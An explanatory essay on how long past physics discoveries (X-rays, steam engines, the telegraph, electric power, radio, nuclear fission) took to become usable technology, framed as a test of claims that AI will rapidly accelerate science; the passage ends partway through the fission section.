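# How long fundamental physics takes to become technology, and what the record implies for AI-accelerated science

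## How to measure the time from a discovery to a technology

Fundamental physics is the search for the basic laws of matter, energy, space and time. X-ray machines, nuclear power stations, radio, lasers and the transistors in every computer all depend on its discoveries, but the delay between discovery and technology has varied widely. Surgeons were using X-ray pictures in operations about six weeks after Wilhelm Röntgen reported the rays. Nuclear electricity reached a public grid 58 years after the discovery of radioactivity. Other discoveries have not yet led to a usable device.

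The length of this delay bears on the claim that artificial intelligence (AI) will greatly speed up theoretical physics and so quickly produce transformative technology, meaning technology that changes how whole economies or armies work. The claim is plausible if past delays came mostly from missing theory, and much less plausible if they came from missing materials, machines and factories.

### Stages and terms

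A technology that comes out of physics can pass through five stages. An observed effect is one that experimenters have seen and published, whether or not they understand it. A theory is a published account that explains or predicts an effect. A demonstration is the first device built to show the effect working, whether or not the device is useful. Usable technology is a device or system that people outside the laboratory use for a practical purpose. Wide use means that the technology has become an ordinary part of an industry, a profession or daily life, though there is no agreed point at which this begins.

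"Discovery" can refer to either of the first two stages, the first published observation of an effect or the first published statement of a theory, so each use of the word needs to specify which. The stages can also occur in a different order from the one above. In a theory-first case, such as radio waves, a theory predicts an effect before anyone has observed or produced it.

Nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei, went through the stages in the usual order. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann observed the effect in December 1938, when they found barium among the products of uranium bombarded with neutrons, and published the result on 6 January 1939, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear energy chronology*. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch had worked out over Christmas that the nucleus was splitting, and Niels Bohr and John Wheeler published a full theory in September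 1939. The demonstration was the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's group ran in Chicago on 2 December 1942. The publication rule matters even here, because Fermi's earlier group in Italy had produced fission in 1934 without recognising it.

People argue most about the line between a demonstration and a usable technology. *Epistemic standards for “Why did it take so long to invent X?”*, a post on the blog The Roots of Progress, takes as its example the aeolipile, a small steam-driven turbine that Hero of Alexandria described in the first century. By one analysis the post cites, James Watt's eighteenth-century engine produced a quarter of a million times more torque, or turning force, than the aeolipile. The aeolipile could only show that steam can move things, though some readers conclude from it that the Romans had steam engines. Measured from the aeolipile, the steam engine took some 1,600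 years to arrive, but that figure explains very little.

The lag is the calendar time from a specified discovery to a specified usable technology. It can include idle time, when nobody was seriously working on the technology, and serial time, which is taken by steps that must follow one another and that more workers cannot shorten. The wartime plutonium bomb involved a lot of serial time, because a reactor had to run before there was enough plutonium for a bomb. The project was also a crash programme, which funds many approaches and factories at once to save time, but more money could not have changed the order of those steps.

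A lag can also come from outside the field, when a device needs a complementary technology (another invention, material or industry) before it is useful. Navies did not signal with flag codes until the late 1700s, even though the flags required only coloured cloth and rope. The Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?* explains that sailors need a telescope to read the flags on a distant ship.

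### Where the clock starts and stops

The dates for nuclear energy are well documented, but the lag still depends on which events count as the start and the end. The table gives the lag for three possible starts and three possible ends. Most of the dates come from AIP. The last column ends on 27 June 1954, when, according to Energy Encyclopedia's *The First Reactor*, a plant at Obninsk in the Soviet Union began to supply a public grid.

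| Clock starts | First reactor, December 1942 | First bomb test, July 1945 | First grid electricity, June 1954 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radioactivity, 1896 | 46 years | 49 years | 58 years |
| Neutron, 1932 | 10 years | 13 years | 22 years |
| Fission, published January 1939 | 4 years | 6½ years | 15½ years |

All of these figures are correct, but the longest is about fifteen times the shortest. A writer can therefore make physics look quick to become technology by quoting the time from the discovery of fission to the atomic bomb, or slow by quoting the time from the discovery of radioactivity to nuclear power on the grid.

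Some of these choices are better than others, though. Strictly, the first column does not measure a lag, because the Chicago reactor did no job for anyone outside the project. Neither did the bomb test, although a bomb was first used, on Hiroshima, only three weeks later. A start in 1896, meanwhile, includes more than four decades in which hardly anybody was trying to build a nuclear power source. The U.S. Department of Energy's *The History of Nuclear Energy* quotes the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who wrote in 1904 that a small amount of matter would yield enormous energy if anyone could control how fast radioactive elements decay. But nobody knew how to control the decay, and AIP records that most scientists still doubted in 1934 that they could extract usable energy from the nucleus. Scientific research during those decades did lead to the discovery of fission.

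The Roots of Progress starts counting later still, once an invention is technically possible and somebody would pay for it. This is a sensible way to measure how long people left a feasible device unbuilt. It is a poor measure of the whole lag, though, because it excludes the wait for a material or a machine tool, which is often the largest part of the delay. It also depends on judging in hindsight when a device first became possible.

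The end date is just as hard to choose. Experimental Breeder Reactor I, in Idaho, lit four 200-watt bulbs in a demonstration on 20 December 1951. Obninsk had a capacity of about 5 megawatts. The World Nuclear Association's *What is the history of nuclear energy?* calls Calder Hall in Britain, which opened in 1956 with four 60-megawatt units, the first full-scale nuclear power plant. The U.S. Department of Energy calls Shippingport in Pennsylvania, which started up in December 1957, the world's first large-scale plant. Choosing among Obninsk, Calder Hall and Shippingport changes the lag from the discovery of fission by up to three and a half years.

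Measuring to wide use instead of first use adds decades to the lag. According to the Department of Energy, nuclear plants produced 2.4 percent of American electricity in 1971, 12 percent in 1979 and 19 percent in 1989. If wide use means a tenth of the supply, the lag from the published observation of fission is between 32 and 40 years, more than twice the lag to the first grid connection.

One writer's rule of thumb, from The Roots of Progress, is that a gap of two or three decades between a scientific discovery and a commercial invention is unsurprising. By that standard, fission's 15½ years was fairly quick. Economists who have measured lags across large samples of patents and papers first had to settle the same questions about endpoints. Any list of successful technologies also leaves out discoveries that have not yet led to a technology. Their lags are still running, so omitting them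 makes the typical delay look shorter than it is, a bias called censoring.

### X-rays: a lag of weeks

Röntgen noticed X-rays at Würzburg on 8 November 1895, when a screen glowed nine feet from a glass vacuum tube that he had covered in black cardboard. He spent seven weeks on experiments and submitted a paper on 28 December, according to APS News' *November 8, 1895* (2001), a history column of the American Physical Society. A Vienna newspaper reported the discovery on 5 January 1896, and a New York newspaper reported it on 7 January.

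*Rectification* (Monville and Dondelinger, 2025) traced the first medical uses of X-rays through newspapers and journals of the time. Edwin Frost of Hanover, New Hampshire, took the first X-ray used for a medical diagnosis in the United States on 3 February, 37 days after Röntgen submitted his paper. Before 6 February, a surgeon in Munich had used an X-ray as a guide to remove a needle from a patient's hand, and an operation in Montreal followed on 7 and 8 February. These X-rays were crude, but they count as usable technology because doctors were making decisions with them.

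The lag was so short because the equipment used to discover the rays was also the equipment needed to put them to use. A medical journal's note of March 1896, *Roentgen’s Discovery*, lists what a user needed: an induction coil to supply high voltage, a Crookes tube (the kind of vacuum tube Röntgen had used) and photographic plates. All of these existed before the discovery, so nobody had to design a new machine or purify a new material. Hospitals also had an immediate use for the pictures, because they had patients with bullets and needles in them. Röntgen described how to produce the rays in 84 words, and Monville and Dondelinger point out that American physicists did not have to wait for a translation of his paper. The first American reprint of a translation came out on 5 February, two days after Frost's picture.

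A wrong date can badly distort a lag this short. Michael Pupin, a physicist at Columbia College in New York, wrote in his 1923 autobiography that he had taken the first X-ray photograph in America on 2 January 1896. That was three days before the Vienna newspaper broke the story, and Pupin's own statements from 1896 date the start of his experiments to 1 February. His pictures from that month also show how rough the early technology was. On 15 February he exposed the hand of a lawyer with a shotgun injury for an hour, but the plate was not clear enough and he had to call the man back four days later.

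Doctors still took up X-ray imaging quickly. *Medical Imaging*, a history of the field, counts 1,044 scientific articles on X-rays in the first year. In 1896 a reviewer in a British medical journal, reprinted in *Wisdom from the past* (1971), wrote that a discovery that would have needed years for its full development half a century earlier was "nowadays often matured in as many months". That was a natural conclusion in the spring of 1896, but radioactivity, which Henri Becquerel discovered the same year, did not lead to a nuclear reactor until 46 years later.

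### Steam engines: a negative lag

With steam, the technology came first. Two Englishmen, Thomas Savery and Thomas Newcomen, built the first steam engines that did useful work around 1700, to pump water out of mines. The historian Bruce Hunt writes in *Bruce Hunt on Technology & Science in the 19th Century* that they had some ideas of their own about heat and pressure but no body of knowledge about work and energy to draw on, because none existed. Hunt says Watt's later improvements also owed more to tinkering and careful experiment than to anything like the modern laws of heat.

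The French engineer Sadi Carnot published a theory of heat engines in 1824, in a short book (Project Gutenberg has an English translation, *Reflections on the motive power of heat*). By then steam engines were working mines, driving ships, forging iron and spinning cloth. Yet Carnot wrote that "their theory is very little understood" and that engineers were still improving them almost by chance. He asked whether there is a limit to the work that heat can do, and whether some other substance might do better than steam. To answer, he looked for principles that would hold for every possible heat engine. Norton (2021), in *How Analogy Helped Create the New Science of Thermodynamics*, credits the book with founding thermodynamics, the science of heat and work.

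The first practical engines came about 120 years before Carnot's theory, so the lag between them is about minus 120 years. The starting date is open to dispute, though. Carnot still thought of heat as a weightless fluid called caloric, and APS's *June 12, 1824* (2009) notes that it took another 20 years for anyone to find the mechanical equivalent of heat, the fixed rate at which work turns into heat. Counting from that result instead gives a lag of about minus 140 years.

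The negative figure means that a lack of theory cannot have delayed the invention of the steam engine, but it may have delayed the engine's improvement. More than 50 years separate Newcomen's engine from Watt's, and Carnot's complaint about progress by chance suggests that a theory of efficiency would have been useful in that period.

### The linear model

Steam is the standard counterexample to the linear model, the view that basic research leads to applied research, then development, then products. Many writers trace the model to Vannevar Bush, who directed American military research during the Second World War. His 1945 report, *Science, the Endless Frontier* (reissued by the US National Science Foundation, NSF 2023), argued for government funding of basic research in peacetime. Bush called basic research "the pacemaker of technological progress" and the source of "scientific capital",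 the knowledge that practical applications have to draw on. In *The Linear model of innovation*, Godin (2006) finds the model's origin much less clear. It developed in three steps, through three scientific communities, and the people who used it rarely cited a source. Godin considers official statistics a main reason the model has survived its critics.

The main objection is that technology often leads science. Hunt argues that the influence ran from technology to science in some of the most important cases of the nineteenth century, including the steam engine and the telegraph. Bush granted that American mechanical ingenuity had greatly advanced the technical arts in that century, but he added that it built largely on the discoveries of European scientists, and he thought that the situation had changed by 1945. He was plainly right that science came first for nuclear energy, since nobody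 could have built a reactor by tinkering before the discovery of fission. CSPO's *Science*, an essay on American science policy, defends the model more modestly, as a simplification that was useful in 1945, when the problem was how to keep organised science going without leaving it under military command.

Bush promised very little about timing. He wrote that nobody can accurately predict the results of a particular piece of basic research, and that its benefits reach different industries at different speeds. His best example of a short delay was penicillin, which went from the laboratory to large-scale production in a fraction of the usual time. He attributed that speed to the government's coordination and support of the development work after the discovery.

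## Electromagnetism: the telegraph, electric power and radio

The telegraph, the power station and the radio all came out of electromagnetism, the study of how electric currents and magnets act on each other, but their lags were very different. A railway was using the telegraph 19 years after the discovery of the effect behind it. Public electricity supply took 51 years, and radio took 34 years from the theory that predicted it. Because the three share most of their physics, comparing them helps to separate delays caused by missing knowledge from delays caused by missing equipment.

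### From Ørsted's needle to Faraday's disc

Alessandro Volta's battery of 1799 gave experimenters their first steady source of electric current. In April 1820 the Danish physicist Hans Christian Ørsted found that a current in a wire turns a nearby compass needle. In a colleague's account of the lecture, quoted in *The birth of the electric machines* (Al-Khalili, 2015), Ørsted first laid the wire at right angles to the needle and saw no effect. When he laid it parallel, the needle swung almost a quarter turn, and when he reversed the current, it swung the other way.

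Michael Faraday, at the Royal Institution in London, used this effect to produce continuous motion the next year. He hung a wire so that its lower end dipped into a cup of mercury with a magnet in the middle, and the wire circled the magnet for as long as current flowed. This was the first electric motor, though it could not drive anything. According to *The Continuity of Scientific Discovery and Its Communication*, Faraday began the experiments on 3 September 1821 and had described the wire's "never ending circle" in a letter by 12 September.

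Faraday took another ten years to produce electricity from magnetism, partly because he spent much of 1825 to 1830 trying to improve optical glass. In 1831 he wound two separate coils of wire on opposite sides of an iron ring, then connected one to a battery and the other to a galvanometer, an instrument that detects current. The galvanometer showed nothing while the battery current was steady. The needle jumped only when he connected or disconnected the battery, and with a battery of 100 pairs of plates it spun round four or five times.

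The explanation is that a magnetic field drives a current through a circuit only while the field through that circuit is changing. Physicists call this electromagnetic induction. Faraday got the same result by pushing a bar magnet in and out of a coil. Longair (2015), in *‘…a paper …I hold to be great guns’*, credits Franz Neumann with the first mathematical version, in 1845. In modern symbols it is

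voltage = −dΦ/dt

where Φ is the magnetic flux, the total amount of magnetic field passing through the circuit, and t is time. The faster the flux changes, the higher the voltage, and each extra turn of wire adds its own share. The minus sign means that the induced current opposes the change that produced it.

Faraday then built the first generator, a copper disc that turned between the poles of a magnet and produced a continuous current through wires touching its centre and rim. The Royal Society heard his paper on 24 November 1831. Joseph Henry, in the United States, had discovered induction a few months before Faraday but published later, so this report measures the delay from Faraday's work.

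### The telegraph: a weak current was enough

A telegraph only has to move something slightly at the far end of a long wire. A compass needle weighs very little, and a coil with many turns multiplies the force of a small current, so a battery can supply enough electricity. In 1833 the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss and the physicist Wilhelm Weber strung a battery-powered line between the physics laboratory and the observatory in Göttingen. The biographical article *Weber Wilhelm Eduard* gives its length as about 9,000 feet. Gauss and Weber used the line in their own research on the Earth's magnetism, so it counts as a demonstration. William Cooke and Charles Wheatstone tested a needle telegraph beside a London railway in 1837, and by 1839 the Great Western Railway had a working line of about 13 miles out of Paddington. Samuel Morse's line from Washington to Baltimore followed in 1844.

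Even though the telegraph needed so little, the railway telegraph came 19 years after Ørsted's needle. One reason was that early experiments with long wires were discouraging. In 1825 the English mathematician Peter Barlow found that the effect weakened so much over 200 feet of wire that he thought a telegraph impracticable. Two years later Georg Ohm published the law that explains the problem, V = RI, where V is the voltage, I the current and R the resistance. Resistance grows with the length of the wire, so the current falls unless the voltage rises. Henry found a practical solution by experiment in about 1831. He joined many battery cells end to end to raise the voltage and used a receiving coil with many turns. Morse, a painter, could not get a signal through more than a few dozen feet of wire until a colleague told him about Henry's results.

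Batteries were the other obstacle. Volta's original pile lost power as its damp pasteboard dried out, and it was 1836 before John Daniell produced a cell that gave a steady current for long periods.

Hunt describes the telegraph inventors as working more by trial and error than from any deep scientific understanding. That is a fair description of how they built their instruments, but Ohm's law and Henry's experiments gave them knowledge they had failed to find by tinkering. This knowledge was simple, and the industry did not wait for physicists to agree on it. Telegraph cables crossed the Atlantic before 1876, but Longair notes that Ohm's law stayed controversial until that year, when James Clerk Maxwell and his student George Chrystal confirmed it with high precision.

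Theory mattered much more for undersea cables than for land lines. British companies laid a cable across the English Channel in 1851 and one across the Atlantic in 1858, and found that signals arrived late and smeared out. A submarine cable stores electric charge because its insulation separates a conducting wire from conducting sea water, and the charge takes time to build up and drain away. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, had calculated in the mid-1850s that the delay grows with the square of the cable's length, since both the resistance and the stored charge grow with length. The Atlantic company's electrician, Wildman Whitehouse, rejected this analysis and drove the 1858 cable with around 2,000 volts, which probably hastened its failure within weeks. The 1866 Atlantic cable, which lasted, used Thomson's sensitive instruments and far weaker currents.

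Hunt argues that the behaviour of telegraph cables also pushed British physicists towards the idea of an electromagnetic field, an influence filling the space around wires and magnets. Maxwell joined a committee on electrical standards in 1862, when cable engineers badly needed reliable units. So the telegraph, which was first built with hardly any theory, helped prompt the theory that later predicted radio waves.

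### Electric power: fifty years of missing parts

Driving machinery or lighting a street takes far more energy than moving a needle. Batteries could supply it, and in 1838 Moritz Jacobi ran a small boat on the Neva in St Petersburg with a battery-powered motor. But batteries consume zinc, which cost many times more than the coal needed to do the same work in a steam engine. Electric power needed a generator that a steam engine could turn, but Faraday's disc, which acts like a single turn of wire, gave only a tiny voltage.

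Hippolyte Pixii, a Parisian instrument maker, solved the voltage problem in 1832 with a machine whose crank spun a horseshoe magnet past two coils, each with many turns of wire. The current reversed every half turn, so Pixii added a commutator, a rotating switch that swaps the connections at each reversal to keep the output flowing one way. The output still came in pulses, and its strength depended on permanent magnets, which were heavy and rather weak.

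Machines of this kind found a few customers. A Birmingham electroplating works was using a generator by 1844, and in 1862 the lighthouse at Dungeness, on the English coast, got a steam-driven one. Strictly speaking, then, the generator became usable technology 13 years after Faraday's discovery. But these machines were expensive and served narrow purposes, and nobody could have lit a town with them, so that date is a poor guide to when electric power became practical as a general supply.

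Self-excitation, in which a generator powers its own electromagnets, solved the problem of weak magnets. In 1866 and 1867 Samuel Alfred Varley, Werner von Siemens and Wheatstone each arrived at a generator of this kind, called a dynamo. Its electromagnets are coils wound on iron, and iron that has been magnetised keeps a trace of magnetism. When the machine starts to turn, that trace produces a small current, which strengthens the electromagnets, and the stronger magnets produce a larger current. The current stops growing in this way when the iron cannot become any more magnetic.

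A dynamo contains only iron and insulated copper wire, so a skilled builder could probably have made one in the 1830s. This part of the lag seems to have occurred because no one had yet thought of the idea. But three inventors came up with it within months of one another, which suggests that the problem had only recently become worth solving, as lighthouse operators and electroplaters began to ask for larger machines.

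The dynamo's current was still uneven. In 1871 Zénobe Gramme, a Belgian working in Paris, showed the Academy of Sciences a generator with a ring-shaped rotor, similar to one that Antonio Pacinotti had devised in 1860. Gramme wound the ring with many small coils joined in a loop. At any moment some coils are near their peak output, so the total is almost constant. Gramme's machine was the first generator to produce power for industry on a commercial scale. At the Vienna exhibition of 1873 his business partner, Hippolyte Fontaine, connected one machine to another by a long cable and ran the second as a motor, showing that the same design could serve as generator or motor.

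Gramme was a joiner by training and could barely read and write. His design required only Faraday's rule about changing magnetism, not Maxwell's equations, which were six years old when he presented his machine. Theory improved the dynamo later, when power stations were already selling electricity. In 1886 John and Edward Hopkinson published a method for calculating the magnetic field in a machine from its dimensions, and Hunt counts motors and dynamos among the technologies that benefited most from field theory.

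In the 1870s, the generator lacked a popular use. Electric light had been demonstrated long before. Crawford (2019) dates the first battery-powered arc light to 1809, more than two decades before any generator. An arc lamp makes light by driving a current across the gap between two carbon rods. Arc lamps suited streets and lighthouses, but they were far too bright for a living room, and the rods burned away.

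The alternative was to heat a thin filament until it glowed. A hot carbon filament burns up in air, so the lamp needs a good vacuum, which Hermann Sprengel's mercury pump of 1865 first made practical. Joseph Swan in England and Thomas Edison in the United States both had usable bulbs by the late 1870s. Edison's carbon-thread lamp of October 1879 glowed for about half a day. Within a year or so his laboratory had bamboo filaments that lasted over a thousand hours, long enough that households would pay for them.

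Edison also had to get the current to the lamps without spending too much on copper. A current I flowing through cables of resistance R wastes I²R of power as heat, while the power delivered is voltage times current. For the same power delivered, doubling the voltage therefore halves the current and cuts the loss to a quarter, or allows the same loss with a quarter of the copper. Edison's team chose thin, high-resistance filaments, which could run at about 110 volts and draw little current. Theory contributed to this design, but it dated from the 1820s and 1840s.

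The Pearl Street station began supplying electricity to the public in lower Manhattan in September 1882, 51 years after Faraday discovered induction. It combined steam engines, large dynamos, underground cables, meters and lamps, so customers did not need their own generators. None of the steps after Faraday's discovery required another new law of physics. The delay came from complementary technologies, since few people would buy a generator without lamps to power, and lamps were too expensive to run until generators became cheap.

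### Why factories gained only in the 1920s

The first electric motors were driving factory machines in 1883, the year after Edison began to sell power, but industry didn't see the benefit until about four decades later. The economist Paul David made this delay famous in a 1990 article that compared the dynamo with the computer. He pointed out that around 1900 only 3 percent of American homes had electric light, and motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in factories (recounted in Pethokoukis, 2023, *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*). Both figures reached half in about the 1920s.

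Devine (1983) describes in *From Shafts to Wires* how factories used steam power in the meantime. One large engine turned iron or steel shafts that ran along the ceiling the length of each floor, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. Every shaft turned all day, no matter how few machines were in use, and a broken shaft could stop an entire room. The machines had to stand in rows beneath the shafts, regardless of the order the work required.

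At first, owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts. From the 1890s many moved to group drive, in which each motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent. But fuel for power was only about half a percent to 3 percent of the cost of making a product, so the saving was less than 1 percent of total cost.

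The large gain came from unit drive, which gives each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, run overhead cranes where the shafts had been, and put up lighter buildings. In factory reports that an engineering professor summarised in 1901, output often rose by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and workers. So some manufacturers knew about the advantage twenty years before most of industry had it. Unit drive was expensive to install because each motor had to handle its own machine's peak load, so a plant could need five to seven times the total motor capacity that group drive required.

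David gave two main reasons for the slow spread. Replacing a factory that still worked was unprofitable, so owners waited until the old plant wore out. The new layouts also had to be worked out separately for many kinds of factory, which required a generation of architects and electrical engineers experienced in the method. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, add that the price of electricity fell substantially in real terms only after 1914, as large regional power stations replaced small private ones.

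| Year | Electric motors' share of mechanical power in US factories |
|---|---|
| 1889 | about 0.3 percent |
| 1899 | under 5 percent |
| 1909 | 25 percent |
| 1919 | just over 50 percent |
| 1929 | 78 percent |

Productivity followed the same timetable. American manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades before the end of the First World War, then by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929. David and Wright found that growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a cause that affected nearly all of manufacturing at once, such as electrification.

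The electric motor was probably not the only cause of the gain. Mass immigration from Europe stopped during the First World War, and American laws of 1921 and 1924 kept it low. After 1920 the hourly industrial wage was 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier, so employers had good reason to use labour more carefully whether or not they used electric motors. David and Wright conclude that electrification and the change in the labour market reinforced each other.

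Still, the productivity gains arrived about 40 years after Pearl Street and 90 years after Faraday's ring, which suggests that useful physics can take decades to transform an economy even after somebody makes it work. Developing the dynamo faster could not have removed the decades spent rebuilding factories, because speeding up one stage saves at most the time that stage took.

### Radio: the theory came first

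Radio is the main theory-first case in this period. Maxwell wanted to put Faraday's results into mathematical form, and in 1861 and 1862 he published a mechanical model in which rotating vortices fill all space, with small wheels between them to stop them rubbing. He called the model awkward and did not claim that the wheels existed, but it led him to a new effect, in which a changing electric field produces a magnetic field. Faraday had already shown that a changing magnetic field produces an electric one. In 1865 Maxwell restated the whole theory without the wheels, as 20 equations in 20 variables.

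If each field can produce the other, a disturbance can keep itself going and travel. For a wave moving through empty space in one direction, x, two of the modern equations reduce to

∂E/∂x = −∂B/∂t

∂B/∂x = −ε₀μ₀ ∂E/∂t

where E is the electric field and B is the magnetic field at right angles to it. The first equation is Faraday's induction and the second is Maxwell's addition. Combining them to eliminate B gives

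∂²E/∂x² = ε₀μ₀ ∂²E/∂t²

which is the standard equation for a travelling wave. Its speed is

c = 1/√(ε₀μ₀)

The electric constant, ε₀, determines how strongly charges act on each other, and the magnetic constant, μ₀, does the same for currents. Experimenters can find the product of the two constants with charged jars and coils of wire, without using light. Weber, of the Göttingen telegraph, had done so with Rudolf Kohlrausch in the 1850s, and their result implied a speed of 310,740,000 metres per second. In his 1865 paper, extracted on physics.info, Maxwell compared this with Hippolyte Fizeau's measured speed of light, 314,858,000 metres per second. Léon Foucault's more recent figure was 298,000,000. The electrical value was within about 1 percent of Fizeau's and about 4 percent of Foucault's, and Maxwell concluded that light is an electromagnetic wave.

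Nothing in the equations restricts such waves to the frequencies of visible light. In principle an electrical circuit could produce them, but nobody showed this convincingly for more than twenty years. The difficulty of Maxwell's theory was a larger obstacle than missing equipment, which explains little of the delay. Instrument makers had been selling high-voltage induction coils since the 1850s, and William Thomson had published a theory of oscillating electrical discharges in 1853. But few people could follow Maxwell's theory, and Longair quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson's judgement that the next generation had to make its concepts clear. Even some of the British physicists who knew it best, including George FitzGerald and J. J. Thomson, doubted that anyone would ever detect artificial waves.

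David Hughes, an inventor in London, probably detected radio waves in 1879, when he picked up signals from a spark transmitter while walking along the street, at distances of up to several hundred yards. When he showed the effect to members of the Royal Society, the mathematical physicist George Stokes attributed it to ordinary induction, and Hughes did not publish. This report counts a discovery only once it is published, so it does not measure the delay from Hughes's work. His experience suggests that somebody could have found radio waves without Maxwell's theory, and that an expert's use of existing theory could delay a discovery.

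Heinrich Hertz's work at Karlsruhe in Germany also began with an accident. While demonstrating induction to a class in 1886, he noticed surprisingly strong sparks in a nearby circuit. According to Fraunhofer HHI's *The most important experiments of Heinrich Hertz*, he obtained induction between two open circuits 1.5 metres apart on 13 November, and by 2 December he had found resonance, the strong response of a circuit whose natural frequency matches the incoming one.

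Hertz's transmitter was a straight wire with a small gap in the middle and metal spheres or plates at the ends. An induction coil charged the two halves until a spark jumped the gap, and the charge surged back and forth along the wire, giving off waves. One of his receivers was a loop of wire with a tiny gap that he could adjust with a screw. When a wave arrived, it drove a current in the loop and a faint spark crossed the gap. The spark was about a hundredth of a millimetre long, according to WHYY's *The history of Heinrich Hertz and the discovery of radio waves*, so he darkened the room and watched through a microscope.

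To show that something was travelling through the air, Hertz reflected it from a metal sheet on the wall. The outgoing and returning waves combined into a fixed pattern, with points where the spark vanished and points where it was strongest. Neighbouring points of the same kind are half a wavelength apart, and wavelength multiplied by frequency gives the speed. The US National MagLab's *Heinrich Hertz* records that he announced his first results in late 1887 and later showed that the waves, like light, could be focused, refracted and polarised.

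Hertz calculated the frequency of his waves from the dimensions of his circuit, and his early data gave different speeds for waves in air and waves along a wire, although Maxwell's theory requires them to be the same. Later experimenters, including Édouard Sarasin and Lucien de la Rive in 1893, found that the speeds agree. Well before then, other physicists had accepted that the waves existed.

Hertz's waves remained a laboratory subject for several years. Receiving messages with them required a better detector, because the sparks that revealed the waves were too small to see without a microscope. In France in 1890, Édouard Branly found that loose metal filings in a glass tube conduct electricity much better after a nearby spark. The tube, which Oliver Lodge later named the coherer, could switch on a battery circuit to ring a bell or work a telegraph printer. A small hammer then shook the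 filings loose for the next signal.

Guglielmo Marconi put these parts together near Bologna in 1895. He added a telegraph key, connected one side of the circuit to the ground and the other to a raised wire, and improved the coherer by trying many mixtures of filings. His receiver picked up the signal well over a mile from the transmitter, on the far side of a hill. In March 1899 the crew of a lightship off the English coast used his equipment to request help for a ship that had run aground. 1899 is a reasonable date for radio becoming a usable technology, 11 years after Hertz's main experiments.

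Marconi worked mostly by trial, which was lucky when he attempted long-distance radio. In 1901 he reported receiving a signal across the Atlantic, although many physicists expected the curve of the Earth to block radio waves over long distances, since the waves should travel in straight lines. Only in the following year, according to National MagLab's *Electromagnetism History*, did Oliver Heaviside and Arthur Kennelly propose that an electrically conducting layer high in the atmosphere had allowed the signal to get past the curve.

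Coherers were slow and unreliable, and they could detect only the presence or absence of a wave, which was enough for Morse code but not for speech. In 1904 John Ambrose Fleming, who was advising Marconi's company, patented a valve based on a side effect of the electric lamp. A hot filament in a vacuum gives off electrons, so if the bulb also contains a metal plate, current can flow between them in only one direction. The valve turns the rapidly alternating current from an aerial into a one-way current that a meter or telephone earpiece can register. Many operators preferred cheap crystal detectors, which did the same job. Lee de Forest's audion of 1906, which had a third electrode that controlled the current, was a much better detector than Fleming's valve, and from about 1912 engineers learned to use it as an amplifier. Regular broadcasting began around 1920.

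Radio therefore depended on the electric lamp, which had depended on the vacuum pump. Maxwell's theory enabled Hertz to recognise what he had found, and without it the waves might have gone unrecognised for longer, as they did with Hughes. But 34 years passed between Maxwell's paper and the lightship's call, and it took 23 of them for anyone to publish a convincing observation of the waves. Most of the remaining 11 years went into developing detectors and aerials, and Maxwell's equations were of little help in designing them.

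Each lag in the table below starts at the effect or theory that the technology uses. Electric power has two lags because the first working generators served only specialised trades.

| Stage | Telegraph | Electric power | Radio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed effect | Current moves a needle, 1820 | Induction, 1831 | Radio waves, 1887–88 |
| Theory | Ohm's law, 1827 | Faraday's rule, 1831; Neumann's equation, 1845 | Maxwell's equations, 1865 |
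| Demonstration | Göttingen line, 1833 | Faraday's disc, 1831; Pixii's generator, 1832 | Hertz's apparatus, 1887–88 |
| Usable technology | Railway telegraph, 1839 | Electroplating, 1844; public supply in New York, 1882 | Lightship service, 1899 |
| Wide use | 1850s | 1920s, in factories | 1920s, with broadcasting |
| Lag to usable technology | 19 years | 13 years to electroplating; 51 years to public supply | 34 years from theory; 11 years from observation |
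| Main causes of delay | Steady batteries; knowing how to drive a long wire | Strong, smooth generators; a lasting lamp; a supply network | Recognising the waves; sensitive detectors |

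## Nuclear fission: from discovery to bomb in under seven years

Surgeons could use X-rays within weeks because laboratories already owned the equipment. A fission bomb needed fissile material that nobody had isolated in useful amounts, and producing it took some of the largest factories in the world. Fission still went from a published observation to a weapon in six years and seven months, which makes it the strongest evidence that physics can become technology quickly even when the engineering is hard.

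### Two forecasts from 1933

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford told the British Association, a scientific society, that experiments had shown that hopes of releasing energy from split atoms were "moonshine". *Splitting the Atom* (1933), in New Zealand's Ashburton Guardian, summarised his remarks two days later. He had good reasons for his view, because physicists at the time split nuclei by firing protons or alpha particles at them, and the nucleus repels these particles because both it and they are positively charged. Only about one fast particle in a million hit a nucleus directly, according to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), an official history from the US Department of Energy. Albert Einstein compared the method to shooting in the dark at scarce birds.

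Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany when the Nazis took power, read about the speech in London. *Three questions about the sustained nuclear chain reaction* (Anderson, 1973) quotes Szilard's account of what followed. While crossing a street, he thought of using neutrons, which can enter a nucleus freely because they have no charge. If some element released two neutrons for every one it absorbed, a large enough mass could keep a reaction going and release energy on an industrial scale.

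Szilard applied for a patent in 1934 and assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. Nobody could have built a reactor from it, because Szilard did not know which element to use and his first guesses were wrong. Rutherford had correctly judged the methods of 1933. Szilard's idea was also correct, but progress depended on a reaction that physicists did not observe for another five years.

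### How a nucleus splits

In December 1938, Hahn and Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded. This was puzzling because a barium nucleus has 56 protons and a uranium nucleus has 92, and every nuclear reaction known until then had removed only small pieces from a nucleus.

Meitner and her nephew Frisch solved the puzzle with Bohr's picture of the nucleus as a drop of liquid. Surface tension holds the drop together, but the repulsion between protons weakens it. Frisch calculated that this repulsion would cancel the surface tension in a nucleus with about 100 protons, so uranium is close to the limit. An extra neutron can make the drop stretch and divide in two. The fragments then repel each other and fly apart with about 200 million electronvolts of energy. Meitner used Einstein's equation to check this figure against the mass the nucleus loses. Burning a carbon atom releases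 about 4 electronvolts, roughly 50 million times less than splitting a uranium nucleus.

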